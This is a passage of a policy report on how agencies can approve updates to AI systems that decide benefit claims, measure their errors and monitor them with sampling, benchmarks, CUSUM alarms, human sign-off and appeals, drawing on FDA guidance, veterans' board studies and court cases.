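At the other extreme, the agency could send every change back to the experts. This would have forced an early discussion of the altered DNA program in New York. But it would take a lot of expert time. If three experts each spend 20 minutes on each of 300 files, one approval takes 300 hours. If the supplier and the agency together make 24 changes a year, approvals take 7,200 hours, or the work of four or five full-time experts.

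Requiring fresh approval also delays repairs. If the agency finds the cause of those 1,000 wrong refusals a year and then waits three months for approval of the corrected instructions, it will wrongly refuse another 250 people in the meantime. Staff who expect such a wait may stop proposing small corrections.

Frequent testing also makes it more likely that a faulty version will pass by chance. A version that makes serious errors in 3% of claims has only about a 5% chance of getting through 100 randomly chosen files without one. But if the agency tests 20 such versions, each on fresh files, the chance that at least one passes is about 62%. Reusing the same files is worse, because developers will learn to tailor the system to them. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that even a sealed set of cases stops being independent once developers use its results to guide revisions.

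### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI seek approval for planned changes in advance. A manufacturer does this by submitting a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

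The plan has to be narrow. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, a law firm's account of an earlier FDA draft covering all devices, says that a manufacturer should list only a few specific, testable changes, and that the plan becomes part of the device's authorisation. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) adds that the manufacturer must give a reason for each change and set success criteria beforehand. A table then matches each change to its tests.

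Some changes fall outside any such plan, including new patient populations and most changes that may need new clinical data, according to the FDA Group, a consultancy. The final guidance also covers when a modification still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The benefit agency could write a similar plan and have its experts approve it along with the first version.

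| Change | What the agency does before using it |
|---|---|
| Faster servers, same model | Reruns the reference cases |
| Amended statute | Has experts decide claims from before and after the amendment, then checks that the system applies the right text to each |
| Edited instructions or settings | Compares the old and new versions on closed files, with experts reading the claims on which they differ |
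| New model from the supplier | Makes the same comparison on more files, including rare kinds of claim, and tests the whole installation on current claims |
| New kind of claim, or a move from drafting decisions to making them | Seeks fresh approval |

This division reflects what the experts examined for the first approval, which was a particular task on particular kinds of claim. Their approval therefore can't extend to a different task or to kinds of claim they never saw. For other changes, the approval can stand if a test shows that decisions are still as good. Whether a change is also a "substantial modification" in law is a separate question.

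Comparing versions takes much less expert time than approving a system from scratch. Suppose the agency runs the old and new versions on 10,000 closed files and they disagree on 200. Since the agency must either grant or refuse each claim, exactly one version is right in each of the 200, and the experts need to read only those. If they side with the new version in 120 and the old one in 80, the new version makes 40 fewer mistakes per 10,000. The experts should still look for patterns in the 80 new mistakes. If nearly all of them involved handwritten forms, the agency would have to fix that problem before switching, even though the new version makes fewer mistakes overall.

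This method finds only differences, so it misses mistakes that both versions make. It also requires a fairly consistent system. If a version changes many of its own answers when the agency runs it again, as GPT-4o did, most disagreements between versions may be noise. The agency then has to run each file several times and compare how often each version grants the claim. It also has to do this while both versions are still available, which may mean within the supplier's notice period.

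The main danger of approving a range of changes in advance is that small losses add up. If the plan lets each change raise the error rate by up to half a percentage point, ten permitted changes could take it from 3% to 8%, or from 1,500 wrong decisions to 4,000 in a caseload of 50,000. The agency can prevent this by also comparing every new version with the stored results of the version the experts originally approved. Whoever writes the plan will also fail to foresee some changes, and those need fresh approval, however small they look.

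For most agencies, this third rule is best, with the version frozen between planned changes. Freezing alone leaves people with errors that the agency knows how to correct, while constant re-approval takes experts away from the changes that most need their attention. However, Abou Mrad and colleagues note that the FDA's guidance sets no thresholds for language models that judge other systems' output, so an agency would have to decide for itself how many additional wrong refusals, if any, it would accept in return for fewer wrong grants.

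Abou Mrad and colleagues also want the criteria for reversing a change to be set in advance. For example, the benefit agency might return to the previous version if checks on the first 1,000 decisions found more than 40 serious errors. If the supplier has already shut that version down, the agency will need enough trained officers to decide the claims themselves while it repairs the new one.

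## How can errors be measured when experts disagree about the right answer?

A rule that restores the previous version after 40 serious errors in 1,000 decisions works only if reviewers can agree on what counts as an error. If the letter to the warehouse worker gives the wrong date for her claim, cites a tribunal ruling that does not exist, or overlooks a rule that plainly applies, any competent reviewer with the file can confirm the mistake. But two careful tribunal members may disagree about whether someone who can stand for half an hour only "on a good day" qualifies for the benefit, and neither can prove the other wrong.

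Agencies have long known that experts can disagree about the right answer. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) that the veterans department itself accepted that equally competent adjudicators could often reach different decisions on the same evidence. GAO's *Social Security Disability* found that judges hearing disability claims were far more likely than first-level examiners to conclude that a claimant could not work, even when both had the same evidence.

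### Why a disagreement rate is not an error rate

Abou Mrad and colleagues, writing about AI models that grade clinical notes, distinguish questions that have a definite answer from those that call for judgment. If experts disagree about a question with a definite answer, they should settle on one and mark the system against it. On questions of judgment, they should record their disagreement and check whether the system's answers fall within their range. The benefit agency therefore needs to measure how often the system makes errors that anyone can verify. It also needs to compare how often the system disagrees with experts to how often experts disagree with each other.

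Suppose two officers independently decide the same claims and disagree on 20% of them, while the AI system disagrees with an officer on 22%. It would be wrong to report a 22% error rate for the system, because the same reasoning would give each officer a 20% error rate.

If every claim has one right answer and everyone's mistakes are independent, the agency can calculate error rates from how often decisions differ. Two officers who each err with probability *e* disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. They disagree on 20% of claims, so 2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.20, and *e* is about 11%. The system disagrees with an officer on 22% of claims. If it errs with probability *a*, then *a*(1 − *e*) + *e*(1 − *a*) = 0.22, and *a* is about 14%.

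Independence is a strong assumption, though, and without it the same two figures fit very different systems. One possibility is that the system is never wrong, both officers are wrong together in 12% of claims, and exactly one of them is wrong in another 20%, so that each officer is wrong in 22%. The system could also be wrong in far more than 14% of claims if it shares a misreading of the law with the officers, because shared mistakes produce no disagreement. Where the law leaves room for judgment, some disagreements may involve no error at all.

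The two-point gap may also be chance. If the 22% comes from 500 claims, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 26%.

### Reference cases

Rerunning reference cases takes the least work of any measure. The files and the experts' answers stay fixed, so a change in the score suggests that the software has changed, apart from random variation in its output.

For the same reason, the score is weak evidence of how the system handles current claims. When complex claims became more common in the earlier example, the error rate doubled to 6%, but a reference set with the original mix would still show 3%. After an amendment, the answer key becomes partly wrong, and a system that correctly applies the new limit will seem to have got worse. Organisers also tend to drop files on which the experts could not agree, so the set contains hardly any contested judgments. Abou Mrad and colleagues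 recommend pairing fixed cases with expert review of new ones.

### Blind re-decision by several experts

To gather fresh evidence, the agency can draw a random sample of recent claims and have several experts decide each one independently, without seeing the system's decisions. Seeing those decisions could sway the experts. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

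Having one expert judge each claim would be cheaper, but the result would depend on which expert was chosen. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists read the same transcripts under the same guidelines. The urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.

Experts also need to apply the same legal standard. In the early 1980s, the US Social Security Administration had two of its units review a sample of 3,600 disability decisions by its judges. One unit used the standards that governed first-level examiners, and the other used different ones. When two such reviews reach different results, the standards themselves may conflict, and the agency has to resolve that conflict before it can blame anyone's judgment.

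*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix handles this problem in a much less serious setting, where AI models grade short texts explaining why it recommends a title. Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 texts, and Netflix treats their majority verdict as the right answer. An alert goes off if an AI grader scores more than two standard deviations below the average human rater. The permitted range widens when the texts are hard, because people disagree more about them.

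Careless raters would widen it too. The comparison is also biased, because each rater helps form the majority against which Netflix scores them. Suppose three experts and an AI adjudicator each err independently in 10% of claims. Each expert will differ from the experts' majority in 9% of claims and the system will differ from it in about 12%, although all four are equally accurate. The agency could avoid this bias by using four experts, and comparing each expert with the other three and the system with any three of the four.

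Adding more experts doesn't help detect mistakes they all make. If a training course taught every tribunal member the old version of a rule, the panel will agree on the wrong answer. Experts also can't tell from the file that a doctor's letter is untrue, however many of them read it.

### Paired cases

The agency can test for bias by running two copies of a file that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the claimant's name or nationality, and comparing the results. Volokh proposed this for a witness's race or sex. The test is especially useful for contested claims because it doesn't require a right answer. A foreign surname should not change the result, even if nobody can say whether the warehouse worker should get the benefit.

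Suppose the agency runs 1,000 such pairs and the two decisions differ in 40. The system may just be inconsistent, so the agency should also run some identical pairs to see how often the decisions differ anyway. The direction of the differences is more informative. If the foreign name lost in 20 of the 40 pairs, there would be no sign of bias, but if it lost in 30, chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 0.2% of the time.

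The method detects only the direct effect of traits that testers think to change. PATTERN does not score race, so changing a prisoner's recorded race would not reveal the racial overprediction in its scores. Finding that kind of bias requires comparing predictions with real outcomes for each group. Two copies of a case can also get matching results because the system wrongly refused both.

### Prospective benchmarking

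Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, propose that agencies keep comparing AI with human decision-makers after adopting it. In what they call prospective benchmarking, an agency would have people decide a random share of new cases without AI, then compare the results with those from cases where it used AI.

One of their examples is Insight, software that flags possible errors in draft disability decisions at the Social Security Administration. The agency would switch Insight off for a random set of cases and compare those decisions with the rest. Random selection makes the comparison fair. When the same agency tested whether using software to group similar cases saved time and reduced errors, it compared branches that had volunteered to try it with branches that had refused. Any difference in results may have arisen because the volunteers had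 keener managers.

A benchmark made of cases reserved from the current caseload stays up to date as new kinds of claims appear and litigants learn to game the system. An agency can also use it to hold a supplier to a standard without seeing the supplier's code, and deciding the reserved cases keeps some officers in practice.

The comparison alone can show that officers and the system differ, but not which is right. If officers grant 60% of reserved claims and the system grants 57% of the others, officers may be too generous or the system too strict. To find out, experts would have to review a sample from each group blind. They would need to read about 590 claims from each group to distinguish an error rate of 3% in one from 6% in the other.

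Where the system makes decisions itself, the agency can learn more from the reserved claims by also running the system on them without showing the officers its answers. The agency then has two decisions on each of these claims, and experts can concentrate on the claims where the decisions differ, plus a random sample of those where they match.

#### Using the results in law

Engstrom and Ho suggest several legal ways to get agencies to benchmark their AI systems. Congress could require benchmarking, or tell courts to defer more to agency decisions that a benchmarked system supports. Judges could hold that relying on an unbenchmarked system is "arbitrary and capricious", a ground on which American courts set aside agency action. The president could order agencies to benchmark. Agencies could also start on their own, but Engstrom and Ho have little faith that they will, because an agency has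 more reason to advertise an AI project's successes than to look for its failures.

Claimants could use the results too. A successful appeal against a disability refusal normally reverses only that refusal and leaves the software unchanged. Engstrom and Ho argue that claimants should be able to demand repair of a systematic fault, such as a failure to register balance problems in people with chronic back pain. The warehouse worker cannot prove such a fault from their own file, but a benchmark might show that officers grant many more back injury claims than the system does.

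Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) make a related constitutional argument about American civil courts, where many people have no lawyer. They contend that due process should cover both each litigant's chance to be heard and the methods courts use to secure accuracy across whole caseloads. If judges accepted that, a court's failure to measure its accuracy at all could become a ground for complaint.

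#### Cost, unequal treatment and slack decisions

If the agency reserves 2% of 50,000 claims, humans must decide 1,000 claims a year. At two hours each, the agency would need a little more than one full-time officer, which it could afford. But if roughly 60% of claimants succeed, a sample of 1,000 claims can reliably detect only differences in grant rates of about four percentage points or more. A system that was three points too strict could refuse 1,500 extra people a year without showing up clearly in the benchmark. To detect an error of that size, the agency would need to pool several years of results or reserve more claims.

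Even an affordable review programme can lose its staff in a busy year. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Social Security Administration spent at least $11 million in fiscal 2016 on quality reviews of judges' disability decisions without evaluating whether the reviews worked. GAO also reported that the agency cut back two of its five review programmes because it needed the reviewers to help speed up claims.

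The second objection is that chance determines who decides a person's claim. An officer might grant the warehouse worker's claim while the system refuses a colleague with the same injury. But before AI, her result already depended on which officer opened her file, and random assignment is defensible while nobody knows which decision-maker is better. It becomes harder to defend as evidence accumulates, and Engstrom and Ho accept that the case for reserving claims for officers is weakest when a system has already been strongly validated. If the results clearly favour either the officers or the system, the agency should shrink the group assigned to the other and offer its members a fresh decision.

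The human decisions may also be unrepresentative. Officers who fear for their jobs may take unusual care over reserved claims to make the system look bad, while officers who like the system may rush or give the answer they expect from it. Those who have worked with Insight for years may have stopped looking for anything it doesn't flag. Engstrom and Ho would use teams that include people with long experience from before the software arrived.

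They add that excessive care may be welcome, since the system can learn from it. That is a good reason to keep the decisions for training, but the extra care distorts the comparison between the system and the officers. An agency might withdraw a system for doing worse than officers at their most careful, then replace it with officers working with only their usual care. Mixing the reserved claims, unmarked, into an officer's normal work would help more.

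### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Measuring errors doesn't automatically reduce them. The best evidence for this comes from human judges at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals from veterans who were denied benefits, mostly disability benefits.

The board chose 5–10% of its judges' draft opinions at random and sent them to a team of full-time staff attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before it went out. The programme was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that the higher court sent back. Because the selection was random, any later difference between reviewed and unreviewed decisions would show the effect of the review. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups using nearly 600,000 cases from 2003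 to 2016.

The researchers found that the team's reviews had no appreciable effect on appeals or on the share of cases sent back, and the large number of cases made their estimates precise. Meanwhile, the board told Congress and the public that its decisions were 91% to 95% accurate. When veterans appealed decisions that the team had declared free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, published by SIEPR, the Stanford economic policy institute where Ho works.

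Because veterans choose which decisions to appeal, this doesn't mean that three-quarters of all the board's decisions are wrong. A comparison of how the team and the court judged the same decisions is more damaging. Ho and Marcus write in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the team identified defective reasoning at one-sixth the rate the court did.

The programme's two aims conflicted, because every error the attorneys recorded lowered the accuracy figure. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. David Ames, a co-author who had run the review office, called its product "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems". *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, argues that the board used the programme to placate Congress.

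Some of these problems continued after the study. Curda (2023) testified for GAO in *VA Disability Benefits* that the board checked about 300 random drafts a month but counted only errors it considered "undebatable". In fiscal 2022, reviewers found such errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer appeals process, for an accuracy rate of 91.9%. Over three fiscal years, the court sent back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed.

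About three-quarters of the recorded reasons concerned inadequate explanations. Board officials replied that the standard for explanations is subjective and gives the court wide discretion. Reviewers and judges can indeed reasonably differ about how much explanation is enough. But if so, the 91.9% figure accounts only for mistakes that nobody could dispute, and a veteran reading the annual report would be unlikely to realize this.

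The board also handled the figures poorly. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the work. The board had lost the original error data for two of the four years GAO examined, and it did not track whether judges corrected the errors before the decisions went out. It agreed to most of GAO's recommendations but rejected one to study whether its judges decide consistently. According to GAO's later follow-up, the board is developing monthly reports that show judges which of their decisions the court has sent back.

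An agency with an AI adjudicator has one advantage over the board, because it can correct the software once instead of persuading some 90 judges, but it still has to ensure that somebody makes the correction. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a recommendation from ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, says agencies should periodically check whether their quality reviews achieve their purpose. Choosing decisions for review at random makes that check possible, as it did for Ho and colleagues.

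### How many decisions to check

Suppose the agency has settled what counts as a serious error, and 3% of the system's decisions contained one at approval. It wants to know if the rate has risen to 6%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise. The usual approximation for the number of decisions to check is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.03 × 0.97) + 0.842 × √(0.06 × 0.94)) / (0.06 − 0.03)]² ≈ 257

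or about 260. In that many decisions, reviewers would expect about eight errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one. If the agency treats 13 or more as a warning, it will get one about 5% of the time at the old rate and 79% of the time at the new one.

Smaller changes are much harder to detect. A rise from 3% to 4% means 500 more people with a wrong result in a caseload of 50,000, but detecting it takes a sample of about 2,000 decisions. Changes in how the system handles rare claims are even harder to detect. If 1,000 of the 50,000 claims raise the warehouse worker's problem, a random sample of 260 will contain about five of them, too few to show whether the system has started to mishandle them. As in a panel test, the agency should add more claims of this kind to the sample and report the results for them separately.

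If the agency repeats the test every month with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Waiting for each batch to fill also delays the warning when errors suddenly become common.

### A cumulative sum alarm

A cumulative sum chart, often called CUSUM, updates a running score after every checked decision. The score starts at zero. An error adds ln(0.06/0.03) = ln 2, or about 0.693. A correct decision adds ln(0.94/0.97), which is negative, so it subtracts about 0.031. If the result would fall below zero, the score is zero:

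*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *w*ₜ)

where *w*ₜ is the amount for the latest decision. The amounts come from comparing two explanations. An error is twice as probable if the true rate is 6% as it is if the rate is 3%, while a correct decision is slightly less probable. Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying these ratios, so a high score means that recent results fit a 6% rate much better than a 3% one.

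Each error raises the score, and it takes about 22 correct decisions to bring it back down. At a 3% error rate, there are about 32 correct decisions for each error, so the score keeps returning to zero. At 6%, there are fewer than 16, so the score tends to climb. The score can't fall below zero, which prevents a long period with few errors from masking a later rise in errors.

The agency raises the alarm when the score reaches a chosen level. If that level is 4, the fastest way to reach it is six errors with almost no other decisions between them, since each error adds 0.693 and six add about 4.16. The table assumes that reviewers check 200 random decisions a month from a yearly caseload of 50,000. The first two columns of results are averages for a score that starts at zero.

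| Alarm level | Checks between false alarms, at 3% | Checks before a true alarm, at 6% | Extra wrong decisions before a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 2,300 (one year) | about 190 (four weeks) | about 120 |
| 4 | about 7,000 (three years) | about 275 (six weeks) | about 170 |
| 5 | about 20,000 (eight years) | about 360 (eight weeks) | about 225 |

Raising the level by one makes false alarms about a third as frequent but delays a true alarm by only about 80 checks. Level 4 also compares well with testing separate batches of 260. Batch testing would give a false alarm about every 5,000 checks and take about 330 checks to catch the rise, even if the rise began at the start of a batch. An agency that can investigate an alarm in a day might prefer level 3. An agency that must halt payments at every alarm needs a higher level and has to accept that more people will get wrong decisions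 before a true alarm.

Abou Mrad and colleagues propose risk-adjusted charts of this kind, which doctors already use to monitor surgery. Risk adjustment gives each case its own expected error rate. In the benefit agency, the unadjusted chart would raise an alarm if complex claims became four times as common, because the overall error rate would have doubled. A risk-adjusted chart with expected error rates of 12% for complex claims and 2% for simple ones would not. Running both charts is useful because claimants need protection in either case, but an alarm on the unadjusted chart alone suggests that the caseload has changed.

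Neither would show errors shifting from one group to another while the total stayed the same. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tracks the gap between groups' rates of positive predictions with a cumulative sum. The method adds up the amounts by which the gap exceeds 0.11 and gives an alert when the sum passes 0.1. Narla tested it only on simulated changes, so its false alarm rate in a real agency is unknown.

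For contested judgments, the agency can track how often the system and the experts disagree, instead of tracking errors, starting from the 22% it measured at approval. An alarm then means that disagreement has increased. Either the system or the experts may have changed, and the experts may have changed their views for good reason after a new ruling.

### Checking an AI that grades the system

Three experts who each check 200 claims a month, at 20 minutes per claim, spend a total of 200 hours. An AI grader could read all 50,000 decisions a year, and ACUS suggests that agencies consider AI tools for finding quality problems. But a grader also makes mistakes, and some are hard to see in its results.

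Overall agreement with experts is a poor guide when errors are rare. Abou Mrad and colleagues give an example with 100 notes, five of them unsafe. A grader that passes every note is worthless as a safeguard, yet it agrees with the clinicians 95% of the time, the same as a grader that catches all five unsafe notes and wrongly flags five safe ones. In a real evaluation of software that supports decisions about children's care, AI graders passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

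Across eight designs that Abou Mrad and colleagues report, AI graders detected added or altered facts well but were little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from the same note with one fact removed. A grader that misses omissions could pass a refusal letter that never mentions the warehouse worker's medical evidence.

A grader's figures can fail to show a rise in errors. Suppose a grader detects 80% of wrong decisions and wrongly flags 2% of correct ones. At a true error rate of 3%, it flags about 4.3% of decisions. If the error rate then doubles, and the new errors are mostly omissions, so that the grader detects only 40% of all errors, it still flags about 4.3%.

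Adding more AI graders helps little, since they can share the same faults. In the study of children's care, they agreed with one another more than with the physicians. The agency must have people review a random sample of the decisions that the grader passed, without telling them its verdict. Netflix's weekly sample includes texts that the graders accepted and texts they rejected. During a five-week trial, the graders never fell below the permitted range, but the human raters still found recurring problems that the agreement scores had missed, such as texts that met every criterion but were still confusing.

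### What an alarm should trigger

The agency should decide before launch what happens after an alarm and who can act on it. Engstrom and Ho do not specify who would revise or retire a system. The veterans' board's experience is a reason not to give that power to the office that publishes the accuracy figure.

An alarm should first start an investigation with a short deadline. The alarm may be false, or the reviewers may have become stricter, so investigators should have a second group of experts re-read some of the recent errors and some older decisions. If the rise in errors is real, investigators can sort the errors by type of claim, version and date. If the rise began abruptly on the day of a supplier's update, the previous version should be restored, if it still exists.

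If the errors are concentrated in one kind of claim, the agency should send those claims to officers and keep using the system for the rest. Restricting the system can be better than suspending it, even when its overall performance has become poor. In the earlier example, dividing the claims this way led to fewer errors than officers or the system would have made alone.

Suspension is right when investigators cannot confine the fault to a recognisable group of claims by the deadline, or when a wrong decision does harm that a later correction cannot undo, such as keeping someone in prison. Some events justify acting before any score reaches its limit. Abou Mrad and colleagues would review the system after a single report of serious harm, or when a fixed fault returns. They also warn that switching off an AI that blocks unsafe output may remove a safeguard, so the replacement must be tested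 first. Officers who have kept deciding reserved claims are the obvious replacement, but a team that decides 1,000 claims a year cannot handle 50,000 without help.

Correcting the system does not help people it has already refused. The date when the score was last at zero is a rough estimate of when the errors became more common. The agency should look for every decision with the same fault, starting some months before that date, and check a sample of much older decisions in case the fault was there from the start. If the warehouse worker's refusal has this fault, the agency should reopen it without waiting for her to appeal.

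## Do human sign-off and appeals catch the errors?

Besides sampling and alarms, agencies have two older safeguards: an official who signs each decision and a tribunal that hears appeals. Both deal with errors one case at a time. Officials miss errors when they have too little time or trust the draft too much, and tribunals can't correct wrong decisions that nobody appeals.

### What happens when people check AI advice

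Human review can miss many errors even when no AI is involved. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt collection cases, usually because the defendant has not responded. Court attorneys spend about four minutes checking each file, which averages 55 pages, against more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Because of defects, the court should not have granted any judgment in 4% of them, and it should have awarded the creditor less in 10%.

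The researchers then built an assistant with GPT-4.1 that recommends whether a case meets each of seven requirements and quotes the lines of the file it relies on. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, gave them up to ten minutes per case, and randomly chose which of them would see the recommendations. Average accuracy across the seven requirements was about 88.4% for students working alone, 92.7% for the assistant alone, and 93.7% for students with the assistant. The assisted students were also about a quarter faster.

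This supports using AI assistance more than it supports relying on sign-off as a safeguard. Having a student review the assistant's recommendations lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point, which could be chance. Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. If so, the mistakes they missed account for less than 3.7 points of the final 6.3% error rate, and the other 2.6 points or more must have come from students overriding correct recommendations. In six reviews, the documents did not prove who owned the debt. Finding this defect takes more reasoning than searching, and students found it in three of the six reviews with or without the assistant.

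Court staff know the work better than the students did, but they have less than half as much time. The students also used the assistant for only one session, so the experiment can't show how carefully people would check it after a year of use.

Experience with a task doesn't necessarily make people better at both rejecting wrong advice and accepting correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and US Army cadets at West Point made an identification themselves and then saw a recommendation from a decision support system. Among the public, 9.0% switched to a wrong recommendation, compared with 3.9% of the cadets. But the cadets seemed at least as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice.

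### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably provide it. For example, London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the actual rate. American judges often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain people the tool recommended releasing. Explaining a recommendation doesn't solve the problem, because in several experiments explanations made people trust it more even when it was wrong.

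Most of this evidence predates today's language models and concerns scores or predictions, which give an official little to verify. The Los Angeles assistant, however, provided quotations that let a student check a date against the file. An explanation of how a model reached its answer is less useful for checking, because it mainly gives the reader a reason to believe the answer.

Green also argues that a duty of oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. Legislators who worry about an inaccurate system could ban it or demand its repair, but requiring an official's signature is easier and lets the agency keep using the system without fixing it. Green finds the same problem in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court relied on judges' discretion to guard against faults in COMPAS scores. The court upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. But scores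 can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use them if they may only accompany sentences that judges would have chosen anyway.

None of this means that an agency would do better without sign-off, and Green doesn't propose removing it. Green would require an agency to publish its reasons for using a system, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before adopting it. The objection is strongest against agencies that have never measured how many errors their officials catch.

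### When review helps

Officials sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied child welfare staff who received some wrong risk scores, and Green acknowledges that they overrode many of them. Such staff can compare a score with other information about the family. Earlier research summarised in the study found that people rely too much on software when tasks are complex or time is short, and that they do so less when they expect to answer for their decisions.

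The kind of error matters as much. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented ruling, from errors of omission, such as a missing fact. If a draft refusal misquotes the warehouse worker's doctor, an officer can check the quotation against the doctor's letter. But if the draft leaves the letter out, the officer can discover the omission only by reading the file, preferably before opening the draft, which uses up much of the time the system was meant to save.

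An agency can measure how often its officers catch errors by slipping drafts with known errors into their work and stopping those drafts before they go out. If officers catch 30 of 50, their true catch rate is probably between 45% and 74%. Omissions need a separate count, because officers who catch nearly every invented ruling may still miss most of the letters that a draft leaves out.

Training can steer officials away from uses that are hard to check. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. One received an AI assistant and training in using it, another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course. Judges trained to use the assistant used it about four times as much as those who received it with the general course. They also used it more for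 improving text and less for open-ended legal questions, where the risk of invented cases is greater. In districts with a median share of these trained judges, courts resolved an estimated 6.3% more cases a year.

It is harder to tell whether the decisions were as good. Mehmood and colleagues judged quality mainly by appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, which fell slightly. That is mildly reassuring, but errors can increase even when appeals fall.

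### What a reversal rate can hide

Suppose the benefit agency refuses 10,000 claims and 800 of the refusals are wrong. The appeal rate is 10% among people wrongly refused and 2% among those rightly refused, some of whom misjudge their chances. The tribunal decides every appeal correctly. In a later year, the number of wrong refusals doubles, but only 5% of the people affected appeal.

| | First year | Later year |
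|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 800 | 1,600 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 80 | 80 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 184 | 168 |
| Reversal rate | 30% | 32% |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 720 | 1,520 |

The reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed, is 30% in the first year, although only 8% of refusals are wrong. Even a perfect tribunal corrects only one wrong refusal in ten. In the later year, the reversal rate is almost the same and the number of appeals falls from 264 to 248, so the agency might think little has changed.

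Appeals could drop in this way if a new version of the system wrote clearer and more confident letters, because more people would believe them. An advice centre might also close. In symbols, if a share *e* of refusals is wrong, and wrongly and rightly refused people appeal with probabilities *a* and *b*, the reversal rate is

*r* = *ae* / [*ae* + *b*(1 − *e*)]

The agency knows *r* but not *a*, *b* or *e*, so it still needs a random sample of refusals.

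### The nH Predict lawsuit

A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth relies partly on appeal and reversal rates. Its subsidiary naviHealth makes nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Patients and their families sued in November 2023, alleging that the company used the tool to cut off care under Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide government-funded cover, mostly to older people. They also allege that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

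If both figures are right, 10,000 denials lead to 20 appeals, of which at least 18 succeed. This would be a serious sign of trouble but would not establish the 90% error rate the plaintiffs infer. If wrongly denied patients are five times as likely to appeal as correctly denied patients, a 90% reversal rate implies that about 64% of all denials are wrong. If they are 50 times as likely to appeal, about 15% are wrong. Both calculations assume that the reviewers who decided the appeals were always right.

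The dispute also concerns human sign-off. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the news site STAT that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the tool projected. Such a target would leave staff little freedom to disagree with the tool. UnitedHealth has described the tool as only "a guide" and asked the court to dismiss the case because the patients had not completed their appeals.

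The judge let two claims proceed, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reported. In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents about the tool, including any about whether it was meant to replace doctors' judgment. HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) notes that this order did not decide the merits. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, filed in August 2026, shows the two sides still arguing over which defences the company may raise. The reversal and appeal figures remain allegations.

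### What a useful appeal needs

The warehouse worker first needs to know that the agency used AI, because that tells her what errors to look for. A person might have doubted her doctor, while software might have misread a scan of the letter. Courts are divided on whether to give such notice. According to *The right to a human judge*, an analysis by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, guidance in England and New Zealand does not generally require judges to disclose their use of AI, but Council of Europe guidelines say parties have a right to know. The firm found no binding rule anywhere requiring judges to disclose it. The question affects many litigants. In Jaitley, Linna and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), most of the 112 US federal judges who answered a survey used AI at least occasionally, though 390 others sampled did not reply.

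She also needs specific reasons. If the agency writes that "the evidence does not support your claim", she can't identify the mistake. If it writes that her doctor believes she can stand for at least twenty minutes, she can point out that the doctor wrote "at most". A model's stated reasons may not match the basis of its answer, so her adviser should also be able to see the text the system extracted from her file, the system's version and output, and any changes the officer made.

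Using that record takes time. The worker may need a new letter from her doctor and an appointment with an adviser, while she has no benefit to live on. Green objects that a right to human review after the decision burdens people the system has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use that right. Continuing an existing benefit until the appeal ends would reduce the harm, but someone making a first claim, like the worker, has no payments to continue.

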